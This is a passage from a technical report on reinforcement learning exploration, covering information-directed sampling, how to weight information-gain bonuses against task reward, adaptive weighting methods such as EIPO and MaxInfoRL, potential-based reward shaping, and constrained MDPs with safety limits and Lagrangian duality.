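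Two older rules are the usual comparisons. Thompson sampling draws one possible environment from the agent's beliefs and takes the action that would be best in it. An upper-confidence-bound rule takes the action with the highest plausible reward. In the same simulations, Thompson sampling had an average regret of 28.1 and the best upper-confidence rule 22.8. The knowledge-gradient rule averaged 51.0 because it sometimes settled on a poor action. With normally distributed rewards, an upper-confidence rule tuned for the problem did better than an approximate form of information-directed sampling, averaging 53.8 against 58.4.

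The regret bound does not explain these differences, since Thompson sampling has the same one. Russo and Van Roy derive many of their bounds by calculating the ratio for Thompson sampling, since a rule that minimises the ratio can't have a higher one. The rules differ most when an informative action can't be the best one, because Thompson sampling and upper-confidence rules never choose such an action. Suppose that one of 100 actions gives a reward of 1, the other 99 give 0, and an extra action gives a small reward that encodes which of the 100 is the winner. Thompson sampling tries the 100 candidates one at a time and makes 49.5 mistakes on average. Information-directed sampling identifies the winner by taking the extra action once.

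The rule may also have to randomise. In the example with the known 50% action, an agent that always makes the same choice given the same beliefs can get stuck. If it picks the known action, it learns nothing, so its beliefs and its choice never change. If it avoids this by picking the unknown action whatever its beliefs, it keeps doing so even after the evidence suggests that action is worse. Information-directed sampling randomises between the two, and Russo and Van Roy prove that it never needs to randomise between more than two actions.

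The ratio implies an information weight at each decision. Raising regret by 1% raises the ratio by about 2%, so the agent needs 2% more information to compensate. At the chosen policy it therefore trades reward for information at a rate of

β = Δ / (2g)

This is high when information is costly to get, and the agent recalculates it as its beliefs change.

### From a ratio to a weighted sum

A bandit has few actions to compare, but a reinforcement learning agent has to choose among whole policies. Hao and Lattimore (2022), in *Regret Bounds for Information-Directed Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that learns over L episodes of H steps each, in an environment with S states and A actions. They warn that minimising the ratio could take computing time that grows exponentially with S and H. Their alternative is to choose, before each episode, the policy that maximises

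expected return + β · information gain about the environment

This is the weighted sum from the start of the report without its safety term. The agent can maximise it by averaging its candidate models into one, adding β times the candidates' expected divergence from that average to each step's reward, and running an ordinary planning algorithm.

Adding up the information gain from each step usually counts some information twice, but here the sum is exact. Hao and Lattimore allow the environment's dynamics to differ at each step of an episode, and assume that the agent's initial beliefs about them are independent across steps. A second visit to a state within an episode therefore involves a different set of unknown dynamics. If the dynamics were the same at every step, the sum would count some information twice.

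Their theorem gives the additive rule the same regret bound as the ratio, up to a constant, when

β = √(L · Γ / I)

Here Γ is an upper bound on the information ratio and I is the total information that the agent gains about the environment over all L episodes. A version of their argument shows where the formula comes from. For any regret Δ and gain g, Δ is at most Δ²/(4βg) + βg. The policy with the smallest ratio therefore has Δ − βg no greater than Γ/(4β). The additive rule makes Δ − βg as small as possible, so the same limit applies to it. Summing over the episodes gives

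total expected regret ≤ L · Γ/(4β) + β · I

The first term is large when β is too small, because the agent then passes up information that it could have gained by giving up little reward. The second term is the most reward that the agent can give up for information at a rate of β per unit. With the theorem's weight, the two terms add up to 1.25 · √(L · Γ · I), compared with √(L · Γ · I) for the ratio rule.

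Hao and Lattimore bound both quantities for environments with finitely many states and actions and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. They show that Γ is at most 2SAH³ and I is at most 2S²AH · log(SLH), where H is the number of steps and not an entropy. Putting these limits into the formula gives

β = H · √(L / (S · log(SLH)))

With 10 states, 10 steps and 1,000 episodes, β is about 29. The highest possible return in one episode is 10, so under this rule a nat is worth nearly three perfect episodes.

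The weight grows with L because the agent gives up reward for information once and can use it in every later episode. With 100,000 episodes, the same formula gives about 250. The exact planner also valued the probe more when it had more steps left, but the value it placed on each nat fell as those steps ran out. The theorem's β stays the same through the last episode, even though nothing the agent learns then can help it.

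The formula gives a value of β that comes with a guarantee but isn't tuned. With two actions per state, the bound √(L · Γ · I) for this example is about 1.4 million, although an agent that earned nothing would lose only 10,000. The bound becomes informative after about 35 million episodes. Halving β would slightly improve the additive rule's bound, making it equal to the ratio rule's, so even the proof gives no reason to prefer the theorem's weight.

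The worst case also describes most of the learning process poorly. In *A Bit Better?*, Devraj, Van Roy and Xu (2021) simulated bandits with 40 to 100 actions, one of them slightly better than the rest. The average information ratio started close to its theoretical maximum and then fell steadily. Assuming the maximum in every episode therefore biases β upward, though overestimating the total information I biases it downward.

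Devraj and colleagues also found that better bounds need not mean better performance. They compared information-directed sampling with a version that uses a different kind of entropy to measure information. With 100 actions and two million steps, the bounds suggested a gap of about 1,500 units of regret in favour of the new version, but the simulations showed no clear difference.

### How the rules handle the rare mode

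Chen ran the rare-mode bandit with four probabilities for the rare mode, which depended on how much old data the agent had. The table gives total regret over 500 steps, averaged over ten runs. The greedy rule takes the action with the highest expected immediate reward.

| Probability of the rare mode | Greedy | Upper confidence bound | Thompson sampling | Information-directed sampling | Same, with 0.01 added to the gain |
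|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.377 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 1.06 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.268 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.28 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.182 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.29 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.0066 | 3.31 | 3.31 | 1.79 | 0.15 | 3.31 |

In the first three rows, the greedy rule does as well as information-directed sampling. The probe has the highest expected immediate reward when the probability of the rare mode is between 0.15 and about 0.81. All three rows fall in that range, so the greedy agent chooses the probe for its reward and discovers the mode as a side effect.

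Only the last row tests whether a rule will give up reward for information. The greedy agent plays the default for all 500 steps. The upper-confidence agent does the same, because its bonus depends on the standard deviation of its beliefs, which is only 0.08 for the probe's reward, and the bonus is too small to make up a shortfall of 0.143. Thompson sampling never probes, but at each step it has a 0.66% chance of trying the rare-mode action. On average it loses about 0.96 before it tries the action and 0.77 when it does, for a total close to the 1.79 that Chen measured.

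A one-step rule with a fixed bonus of β per nat could also find the mode, but only if β is above about 3.6. The expected immediate reward is 1 for the default and 0.857 for the probe, and the probe yields 0.040 nats, so β must exceed 0.143/0.040 for the probe to score higher. At β = 1, the agent would behave exactly like the greedy one.

The formula from Hao and Lattimore's theorem would pass this test. With the bandit's ratio and entropy, it gives a β of about 35 for 500 steps, so the agent would probe immediately. For ten steps, β is about 4.9 and the agent would still probe, although the exact planner would not. The loss from this error is small enough to stay within the theorem's guarantee.

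The 0.15 for information-directed sampling in the last row results from a convention. The default gives no information, so its ratio has a zero denominator. Chen treats the ratio of any action with positive regret and zero information as infinite, which rules out the default however small its regret is. The probe has a lower ratio than the rare-mode action, so the agent probes even if only one step remains, when the default would lose 0.0066 on average and the probe loses 0.15.

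Adding a small constant to the information gain removes the infinity and the advantage that came with it. With 0.01 added, the default's ratio is about 0.004 and the probe's is about 0.45, so the agent plays the default forever. Chen got the same result with constants of 0.05 and 0.1. By the same arithmetic, the agent would choose the probe only if the constant were below 0.00008.

Chen's version picks one of the three actions, while Russo and Van Roy's original can mix them. The original needs no special convention because any mixture that includes the probe has a finite ratio. Its best mixture uses the probe 4.6% of the time, so the agent would wait about 21 steps before probing and lose about 0.29 in total. That is twice the loss under Chen's version but far less than under the other rules. The weight implied by the original's ratio is 3.6, the value at which the one-step bonus makes the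 agent indifferent between the default and the probe.

The results are less favourable in Chen's second bandit, where rewards depend on 128 features of the situation and the action. The old data comes from a policy with biased preferences, so the agent starts with a misleading belief. Chen measured regret over 200 steps and averaged it over 20 runs.

| Old samples | Greedy | Upper confidence bound | Thompson sampling | Information-directed sampling | Same, with 0.5 added to the gain |
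|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 42.85 | 4.80 | 10.64 | 7.29 | 3.57 |
| 50 | 18.90 | 1.94 | 4.73 | 2.51 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.113 | 0.445 | 0.152 | 0.641 |

With 100 samples, the upper-confidence rule has the best score, 0.113 (lower is better). Five versions of information-directed sampling, each with a different constant, scored between 0.126 and 0.641. The difference between the best of these and the upper-confidence rule is much smaller than the variation between runs, but the spread among the five shows how much the constant can matter. The plain version did worse than the upper-confidence rule at all three sample sizes, although in the first bandit it was the only version to probe when the rare mode had a probability of 0.0066. The constant that worked best with misleading data was among the worst with good data. The ratio removes the need to choose β, but in practice the added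 constant has to be tuned instead.

### Related rules for setting the weight

The decision-estimation coefficient addresses the problem of a wrong prior. Dylan Foster, Sham Kakade, Jian Qian and Alexander Rakhlin introduced it in 2021, and Hao and Lattimore describe the method built on it as similar in form to their additive rule. The agent keeps a current estimate of the environment and imagines an opponent who chooses the true one. It then picks a distribution over policies to minimise the worst case of

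expected regret − β · expected distance between the true environment and the estimate

The distance measures how much the distribution of observations under the policy differs between the two environments. An environment in which the agent would do badly is less of a threat if the agent's own observations would reveal the error. Because the agent guards against every environment in a specified class, a rare mode counts in full even if old data made it look improbable. The drawback is that the agent is also cautious about very unlikely environments. The distance isn't measured in nats, so a weight from this rule can't be used directly for an information bonus, but the weight serves the same purpose and also generally grows with the number of episodes.

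Active inference, an approach that began in neuroscience, appears to avoid the weight altogether. The designer describes the desired outcomes as a probability distribution p(o), in which better outcomes are more probable. The agent then minimises a quantity called expected free energy, which in its usual form is the same as maximising

E[ln p(o)] + information gain

Both terms are in nats, so the weight on information is always one. The designer sets the trade-off by choosing how sharply the distribution p(o) favours good outcomes, instead of setting β directly. If p(o) is proportional to exp(R/β), where R is the task reward of the outcome, then ln p(o) is R/β plus a constant. Multiplying the objective by β gives R + β · information gain, up to a constant.

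Amorese and colleagues use this freedom openly by having the user of their dishwashing robot specify a normal distribution over time and risk. Its mean is the preferred balance, and its covariance represents how willing the user is to let the robot explore alternatives. Doubling the covariance halves the penalty for missing the preferred balance by a given amount, which has the same effect as doubling β. In the rare-mode bandit, a one-step agent of this kind would probe only if its designer specified that one more unit of reward makes an outcome less than 1.32 times as probable. A designer is unlikely to know this threshold, and may find the ratio no easier to choose than a β of 3.6.

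## How the weight on information behaves in training

Most deep reinforcement learning agents use none of these rules. The designer fixes β by hand and runs an ordinary learning algorithm on the weighted sum of task reward and an exploration bonus, which measures either information gain or a substitute that is easier to compute. If B(π) is the expected total bonus of a policy π, the agent maximises R(π) + β · B(π). The policy with the highest sum may not be the one with the highest R(π).

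*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example of this bias. An agent that sees only a five-by-five patch of a map receives 1 unit of task reward for each step it spends at a goal near the top. A corridor along the bottom contains dots that move to random places at the start of each episode, so the views there keep changing. The agent is also trained with random network distillation, which gives a bonus for unfamiliar views. Bonuses in the corridor are easier to get than the task reward, and the agent did worse than one trained on task reward alone.

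The same thing happens in some Atari games but not in others. The bonus raised scores substantially in Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent rarely earns points by chance, but an agent without the bonus did much better in James Bond, where points are easy to find. Across 61 games, Chen and colleagues estimated the probability that a run with the bonus would outscore a run without it at 0.49, so on average the bonus made no difference.

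These agents used one value of β for every game. When the researchers tuned β separately for a few games, a weight that made the bonus about as large as the task reward raised the score a lot in James Bond but lowered it in Yars' Revenge. The poor result in James Bond may therefore reflect a badly chosen weight more than harm from exploration.

### What sets the effective weight

Suppose an agent can take a familiar action or an exploratory one that earns 0.01 less task reward. The exploratory action gives a noisy reading of an unknown quantity, and after n readings the next one yields about ½ ln(1 + 1/n) nats. If the weight on information is β = 1, an agent that decides one step at a time will explore until it has 50 readings. If the designer multiplies every task reward by ten, exploring gives up 0.1 and the agent stops after 5 readings. If the designer divides the rewards by ten, it explores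 until it has 500.

Researchers try to remove this dependence on units by normalising, which usually means dividing a reward by a running estimate of its standard deviation. Chen and colleagues found that normalising the task reward helped agents with a bonus, especially in games where the bonus had done harm. But normalising changes the bonus's effective weight during training. A reward of 1 that arrives once in 10,000 steps has a standard deviation of 0.01, so normalising turns it into 100. Once the agent has learned to earn it every 100 steps, the standard deviation is about 0.1 and the same reward becomes 10. Each unit of bonus is then worth ten times as much relative to the task reward, even though the agent has already learned how to earn that reward.

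Normalising the bonus can cancel its natural decline as the model improves. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) calculates the bonus from prediction errors. It subtracts the average error in each batch, divides by the standard deviation and replaces negative results with zero. Errors of 1, 2 and 3 become bonuses of 0, 0 and 1.22, and so do errors a hundred times smaller. In the paper's experiments with a fixed weight, the bonus stayed roughly constant throughout training.

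Discounting affects the balance between bonuses and task reward because bonuses tend to arrive immediately and task reward late. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 that lies 300 steps away is worth 0.05 now, while a bonus of 0.01 on each of 300 steps is worth 0.95. With a discount factor of 0.999, the values are 0.74 and 2.59. For the same β, the bonus outweighs the reward by a factor of 19 in the first case and 3.5 in the second.

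The bias need not last if the bonus measures uncertainty that more data removes. *SOMBRL* (Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) adds weighted model uncertainty to the task reward and proves that total regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The weight used in the proof is large enough that, with high probability, a policy's combined score is at least as high as its true return. A policy with a high score must then either earn a high return or visit places where the model is uncertain, which reduces the uncertainty. The proof requires reliable uncertainty estimates, which neural networks don't guarantee, but a radio-controlled car still learned a difficult parking manoeuvre with this method in 20 real attempts.

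Designers either search for a good constant weight or have it tuned automatically during training. *Sample-efficient and Scalable Exploration in Continuous-Time RL* (2025) lists both options for its uncertainty bonus and reports that automatic tuning was effective.

### Weights that respond to task reward

Chen and colleagues' method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), lets an agent pursue the bonus only if this costs it no task reward. With any fixed scale for the bonus already included in B, the problem is to

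maximise R(π) + B(π), subject to R(π) = the highest achievable task return

Nobody knows the highest achievable return, so EIPO trains a second policy, π_E, on task reward alone and uses its return as an estimate. A multiplier α then sets a price on falling short:

min over α ≥ 0, max over π, min over π_E of R(π) + B(π) + α · (R(π) − R(π_E))

For a given α, the mixed policy π maximises (1 + α) · R(π) + B(π). The bonus therefore has an effective weight of 1/(1 + α), which is 1 when α is zero and 0.2 when α is 4. Training repeats three steps:

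1. The reward-only policy collects data, and the algorithm uses the data to improve the mixed policy.
2. When the objective stops improving, the algorithm updates the multiplier: α ← α − step size · (R(π) − R(π_E)).
3. The mixed policy collects data, and the algorithm uses the data to improve the reward-only policy until progress stops again.

If the mixed policy earns less than the reward-only policy, α rises and the bonus loses weight. The algorithm estimates this difference using data from one policy at a time, so the estimate is accurate only if the two policies behave similarly. On the map with the corridor, α fell for the first 500,000 steps, levelled off while the agent was finding the goal, and rose after about a million steps.

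On the 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per game, EIPO had a 0.65 probability of outscoring the reward-only agent (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.67) and a 0.59 probability of outscoring an agent whose bonus declined on a fixed schedule. Some of the gain could have come from finding a better constant weight for each game, so the researchers also compared EIPO with agents whose weights they had tuned for each game. EIPO still did better, but they tested this on only a few games.

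EIPO's advantage is less clear in the games where a bonus helps most. Its average score in those games was 436 times the reward-only agent's, compared with 427 times for a fixed bonus with normalised task reward, and both confidence intervals ran from about 100 to more than 850. EIPO's gains were also less consistent when a bonus for prediction error replaced random network distillation, so the settings for α may need tuning for each kind of bonus.

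Zheng, Ma and Wang (2022), in *CIM*, reverse the roles of reward and bonus. Their method, constrained intrinsic motivation, maximises the bonus subject to a floor on task reward:

maximise B(π), subject to R(π) ≥ c · (the previous policy's task return), with c > 1

Until the agent earns its first reward, the floor is zero and the bonus has its full weight. After that, the floor is the latest result times c, a constant slightly above 1. At each update, a multiplier κ rises by a step size times the shortfall from the floor, and the bonus gets a weight of 1/max(κ, 1). If the agent's success rate settles at 0.8 and c is 1.1, the floor is 0.88. With a step size of 1, κ then grows by 0.08 per update, and the weight falls to about an eighth after 100 updates. The bonus fades whenever progress stops, whether the agent has found the best policy or is stuck.

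Zheng and colleagues tested the method on five simulated control tasks that give no reward until the agent succeeds. It reached an average success rate of 0.8 in a grid world and 1.0 on a pendulum, and was the only method to solve all five tasks consistently. Part of this success comes from prior knowledge, because the designers limited the bonus to two quantities they knew mattered, such as a robot's forward position and speed, out of as many as 376. But versions without the multiplier did worse, and adding it improved several other bonuses. It didn't help a four-legged robot trained with a prediction-error bonus, because the robot had not reached the goal and so had received no task reward for the multiplier to respond to.

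### A weight that responds to information

The *MaxInfoRL* algorithm tunes its information weight without looking at task reward. It builds on soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that rewards an agent for keeping its actions varied. At each state, the policy maximises

expected task value + α₁ · policy entropy + β · information gain

The training procedure sets α₁ by requiring a minimum amount of randomness, and a common rule of thumb supplies the minimum: minus the number of action dimensions. No such rule exists for information, because the amount available depends on the task and on what the model already knows. Sukhija and colleagues therefore compare the current policy with a target policy, which is a copy that follows it with a delay:

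β ← β − step size · (information gain under the current policy − information gain under the target policy)

If the current policy would gain 0.20 nats of information per step and the delayed copy of the policy would gain 0.30, the information weight β rises. The same model supplies both estimates, so an improvement in the model lowers both and doesn't by itself raise β. The rule counters sudden drops in how much information the policy seeks, but the bonus can still shrink as the model improves.

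Sukhija and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated control tasks from the DeepMind Control suite and OpenAI Gym, with five runs per task. They compared it with plain soft actor-critic, a fixed normalised bonus, EIPO, and two agents that only explored for the first 25% of training. It matched or beat every baseline on every task, while each baseline failed on some tasks. On a simulated humanoid robot, it did better than soft actor-critic at walking and running but was slightly slower to learn to stand, which needs little exploration. On three difficult humanoid tasks, a version for camera images achieved the highest returns that the researchers knew of for a method without a planning model. The main drawback is the extra computation needed to train an ensemble of models just to calculate the bonus.

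### A different weight in each state

A single weight treats every novel state alike, although some of them lead towards the goal and others lead nowhere. Nguyen and Nguyen replace it with a small neural network that gives each state s its own weight w(s), between 0.1 and 2. The reward is then

task reward + 0.001 · w(s) · bonus

Before each policy update, the algorithm measures the correlation between the weighted bonus and the discounted task reward that followed. It adjusts the network to increase this correlation, so the bonus grows in states that tend to precede success. A second term pulls the weights towards 1 to keep them from reaching extremes.

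Doubling every weight doesn't change the correlation, so the rule determines which states should get a larger bonus but not how much the agent should explore overall. That still depends largely on the constant 0.001, which the researchers chose by hand. The correlation can also be misleading, because states close to the goal precede high returns whether or not exploring them taught the agent anything.

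The researchers compared this method with five fixed weights on five small grid-world tasks, using five runs each. On the four tasks with doors, keys or boxes, it learned faster early on and varied less between runs. They describe the benefit as more stable and efficient learning, not a higher final score. The fifth task was a large empty room with a reward only at the goal. Nearly every return was zero, so the correlation was uninformative, the weights stayed near 1 and the method had no clear advantage over a fixed weight.

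On the key and door tasks, most weights ended near the minimum of 0.1. Nguyen and Nguyen interpret this as a shift from exploring to exploiting. The correlation alone doesn't explain such a uniform drop, so it isn't clear that the rule would reliably switch exploration off on other tasks.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Another approach is to change the bonus so that the weight can't affect which policy is best. The first section described one such form, γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state), where Φ is a number assigned to every state. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, extend it to potentials that can depend on anything, including the agent's whole history. From step t to the end of an episode at step N, the discounted bonuses add up to

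γ^(N−t) · Φ_N − Φ_t

The best policy stays the same if the expected value of this sum doesn't depend on the action taken at step t. For an ordinary potential, Φ_t is already fixed when the agent acts, so only the final value, Φ_N, can depend on the action, and setting Φ_N to zero removes that dependence.

Ordinary exploration bonuses violate the condition because their total depends on the path the agent takes. A visit-count bonus rewards every unfamiliar state and is never subtracted later, so an agent can collect more reward by taking a longer path. Forbes and colleagues add any bonus as usual, then subtract the accumulated total, adjusted for discounting, at the last step of the episode. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) generalises this by allowing earlier subtraction, for example after a fixed delay, and shows that every potential-based method that preserves the best policy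 has the same form.

Subtracting all the bonuses at the end of an episode worked in small grid worlds but not in long games. With a discount factor of γ, cancelling early bonuses worth 1 unit in total requires a final penalty of 1/γ^(N−1) in an episode of N steps. If γ = 0.99, the penalty is 2.7 for 100 steps and about 23,000 for 1,000 steps. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried the method in Montezuma's Revenge in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, and the agent never scored a point.

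A shorter delay avoids the huge penalty but removes most of the incentive. If the algorithm takes each bonus back one step later, an agent that earns a bonus of 1 on every step receives a net bonus of 1 on the first step and about −0.01 on each step after that. A one-step delay was the best the researchers found, but it still did significantly worse than the unmodified bonus. They also tried shrinking the bonus steadily to zero by the middle of training. Scores were good at first, then dropped rapidly as the bonus ran out and never recovered, which suggests that the agent still needed it.

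Their own method adjusts the bonus only when it would change which actions the agent prefers. One network estimates each action's value in task reward, and another estimates its value in bonuses. If an action is worse than the policy's average on task reward, the algorithm lowers the bonus until the action is also worse on the combined total. If the action is at least as good as average on task reward, the algorithm raises the bonus where necessary. The guarantee depends on accurate value estimates, which an agent lacks early in training, so the most successful version phased the corrections in gradually. Over 20 runs, that version scored higher than the unmodified bonus (p = 0.038), which is modest evidence from a single game.

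In the same experiments, the researchers first gave the bonus a weight of 1, as the original work on random network distillation had done, and then found that the agent learned faster with a starting weight of 0.5. When an adaptive method beats the default weight, part of its advantage may therefore come from a poor default. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) still uses a fixed weight of 1 to train its agents. Its bonus is the fall in a "drive" calculated from four simulated needs. When higher needs always mean a higher drive, the total bonus in an episode can't exceed the drive at the start. This cap limits the bias but doesn't remove it, because the drive at the end still depends on what the agent does.

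*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) defines the potential, Φ, over the agent's knowledge instead of its physical state. If Φ is minus the entropy of the agent's beliefs and there is no discounting, the bonus equals the fall in entropy. In the ten-step version of the rare-mode bandit, an information bonus with β above 2.1 led even an exact planner to probe when it shouldn't. If the potential went to zero after the last step, the planner would collect the same 0.040 nats whether it probed or not, so it would keep to the default.

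When the agent keeps its knowledge from one episode to the next, however, it makes little sense to take away credit for that knowledge at the end of each episode. Lidayan and colleagues prove that this isn't necessary if the potential never falls and has an upper limit. Such a potential eventually stops rising noticeably, and from then on the bonus can't make a much worse policy look best. A potential based on belief entropy doesn't quite meet this condition, because entropy can rise, which lowers the potential. A designer could instead base the potential on the greatest certainty the agent has reached so far.

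They tested the idea on a machine with 100 levers, only one of which pays. When the potential was the number of different levers tried, the agent tried more levers than an agent without a bonus and then settled on the one that paid. With a bonus for varied actions, it kept switching between the paying lever and the others. In another test, a car had to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley:

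| Bonus | Result |
|---|---|
| Current distance from the bottom | The car learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus |
| Change in current distance, as a potential | The best policy was unchanged, but learning was no faster |
| Change in the greatest distance so far, as a potential | The car reached the goal sooner and kept doing so |

The ordinary potential probably failed because it penalized the car for rolling back, which the car has to do to build up speed. Using the greatest distance reached so far removes that penalty. However, the designers had to know that distance from the bottom was worth rewarding, and a suitable measure may be much harder to find in a larger environment.

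### When task reward is a poor guide

EIPO, constrained intrinsic motivation and the correlation rule all use task reward as the measure of whether exploration is still worthwhile. This fails when exploration has to lower task reward before it can raise it. Sukhija and colleagues created such a case by adding a penalty for large actions to several control tasks, so that an agent could settle for doing nothing. EIPO's bonus weight soon fell to zero and the agent became too greedy. *MaxInfoRL* did best on these tasks. The agents with a separate exploration phase came closer to it than EIPO did, partly because the researchers had tuned the length of that phase by hand.

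A constructed example suggests why EIPO stopped exploring. Suppose an agent must give a pendulum 50 strong pushes, each with a penalty of 0.1, before it can swing the pendulum up and earn a reward. The reward-only policy does nothing and scores 0, while the policy trained with the bonus scores −5 as it learns to swing. Because the reward-only policy is ahead by 5, α rises and the bonus shrinks before the agent has seen the reward.

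A long period without improvement doesn't show that exploration is finished either. In most of the Atari games Chen and colleagues tested, α rose during training. In Carnival, α fell near the end, which gave the bonus more weight, and the score jumped. A schedule that had already removed the bonus could have missed that improvement.

*MaxInfoRL* avoids this dependence on task reward but relies more heavily on its uncertainty estimates. If its models' predictions keep differing because of noise, the bonus won't fade. The tuning rule also doesn't check whether the information is useful.

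The delivery robot's loose wheel would be difficult for all the reward-based rules. The fault is harmless on a level floor, so for weeks every probe would delay a parcel without increasing the task reward. A rule that compares recent returns would cut the information weight to almost zero, and the robot would still not know which wheel was loose when it first had to carry a load down a ramp.

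## Safety cost as a penalty and as a limit

The designer of a self-driving car may know what collision rate is acceptable without knowing how much one collision should count against a completed trip. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which introduces a set of simulated robot tasks for safety research, uses this example to compare a penalty with a limit. The car earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. With a fixed penalty, the designer sets the fine before training. If the fares are high enough, the car earns most by driving recklessly and paying the fines. With a limit, the designer sets the acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

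A problem with such a limit is a constrained Markov decision process, and Eitan Altman's 1999 book of that name is the standard reference. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and a reward. The constrained version adds one or more safety costs, each with its own limit. With one cost and a fixed information weight β, the problem is to

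maximise R(π) + β · I(π), subject to C(π) ≤ d

The fixed-penalty version is the weighted sum from the first section, with λ chosen in advance. Information gain fits either version only if the state includes the agent's beliefs or if a bonus calculated at each step is used in its place.

### Four kinds of limit

C(π) is an average, and policies with the same average can have very different risks. Suppose one delivery robot falls once on one shift in 20, and the fall is equally likely at any of the shift's ten deliveries. Another robot falls on only one shift in 200, but on that shift it falls ten times, with each fall making the next one certain. Both average 0.05 falls per shift. In the table, C is the cost of a whole shift and c is the cost of one step.

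| Limit on | Condition | Robot with single falls | Robot with chain falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | E[C] ≤ 0.05 | 0.05, passes | 0.05, passes |
| Probability of violation | P(C ≥ 1) ≤ 0.01 | 0.05, fails | 0.005, passes |
| Worst outcomes | CVaR of the worst 1% ≤ 2 | 1, passes | 5, fails |
| Every step | E[c] ≤ 0.01 in every state | About 0.005, passes | 1 in mid-chain, fails |

CVaR, or conditional value-at-risk, is the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes:

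CVaR_α(C) = min over η of { η + E[max(C − η, 0)] / α }

The best η is the cost at which the worst fraction begins, and the second term adds the average amount by which costs in that fraction exceed η. For the robot with chain falls, half of the worst 1% of shifts contain ten falls and the other half contain none, so the CVaR is 5.

Only the limit on probability favours the robot with chain falls, because ten falls count as a single violation. It suits cases in which several violations are no worse than one, such as a robot that its owner would withdraw after one fall. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) treats the average limit as the standard form and the other three as extensions.

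Unlike a limit on every step, an average limit also lets an agent offset a safety loss in one state with a gain in another. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, gives an example with two states, left and right. On the right, the agent earns 1 in task reward and 1 in safety. On the left, it can stay and earn nothing, or move right, which earns 1 in task reward but loses 1 in safety. Only the first step counts, and average safety must not fall below zero. If the agent starts on the left 80% of the time, the best policy moves right from there with probability 1/4. If it starts on the left only 60% of the time, the probability rises to 2/3. If the two states were rooms with people in them, the people on the left would face more risk because the agent started on the right more often.

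A limit can apply to the final policy alone, which may be enough for a robot that trains in simulation, or to every policy the agent tries during training, as Wendl and colleagues require. Ray and colleagues report the final policy's cost alongside the cost rate, which is the total cost incurred in training divided by the number of steps. If episodes last 1,000 steps and the limit is 25 per episode, a cost rate of at most 0.025 means that the average cost per training episode was within the limit. They acknowledge that this measure can hide instability, since episodes that alternate between costs of 0 and 50 have the same cost rate as episodes with a steady cost of 25.

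### The price of a limit

The link between a limit and a penalty is the Lagrangian. It is the weighted sum J(π) from the first section, written as a function of λ as well as the policy. With S(π) standing for R(π) + β · I(π), the score before safety cost, it is

L(π, λ) = S(π) − λ · (C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

Solving the constrained problem is the same as choosing the best policy against an opponent who sees the policy and then picks λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy stays within the limit, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves the score S(π). If the policy exceeds the limit, the opponent can push L towards minus infinity by raising λ without end, so the best choice is the highest-scoring policy within the limit.

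The dual problem reverses the order by first finding, for each λ, the policy with the highest L, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a penalty. That highest value, D(λ), can't be lower than the best score within the limit, because the policy that achieves that score is one of the candidates and its penalty term is zero or a bonus. The second step is minimizing D(λ) over λ. The duality gap is the difference between that minimum and the best score within the limit.

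The delivery robot can drive on, probe gently or swerve hard. With β = 1, these options score 1.00, 1.15 and 1.39 before safety cost, and their probabilities of a fall are 0, 0.02 and 0.20. If the limit d is 0.05, the swerve exceeds it, and the gentle probe leaves 0.03 of it unused. A robot that swerves a fraction q of the time and otherwise probes gently has an average safety cost of 0.02 + 0.18q, which reaches 0.05 when q is one sixth. The best policy therefore swerves one time in six and probes gently the other five, for an average score of 1.19. Mixing the swerve with driving on could also meet the limit but would score at most 1.10.

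The table gives each action's value of L.

| λ | Default | Gentle probe | Aggressive probe | D(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.18 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| 4/3 | 1.07 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.21 | 1.09 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 1.50 | 1.45 | −0.11 | 1.50 |

D(λ) has a minimum of 1.19 at λ = 4/3, where the two probes tie. This minimum equals the best constrained score, so the duality gap is zero.

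This λ is the rate at which the best achievable score rises when the designer loosens the limit slightly. If d rises from 0.05 to 0.06, the robot can swerve two times in nine, and its score rises by 0.0133, which is 4/3 times 0.01. The value of λ depends on how strict the limit already is. It is 7.5 when d is below 0.02, because the robot then has to mix the gentle probe with driving on. It is 4/3 when d is between 0.02 and 0.20, and zero above 0.20, where the robot can swerve every time.

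The designer can also check the limit by looking at the trade-off it implies. A limit of 0.05 implies that avoiding one more fall is worth about 1.33 prompt deliveries. If the designer thinks a fall does far more damage than that, the limit is too loose.

Even the right λ does not determine which policy the robot should follow, because at λ = 4/3 every mixture of the two probes, including always swerving, has the same value of L. If λ is slightly lower, the robot always swerves and has four times the permitted number of falls, while a slightly higher λ makes it always choose the gentle probe, which is safe but gives up 0.04 of the score.

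Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, every strategy has the same expected result, but the opponent can exploit any strategy except the even mixture by changing moves. Similarly, the right policy has to maximise L at the best λ and also leave the imagined opponent with nothing to gain by changing λ. The difficulty arises because an ordinary decision problem always has a best policy that doesn't randomise, while a constrained one may not. But with finitely many states and actions and n limits, some optimal policy randomises in at most n states, a result Szepesvári takes from Altman's book.

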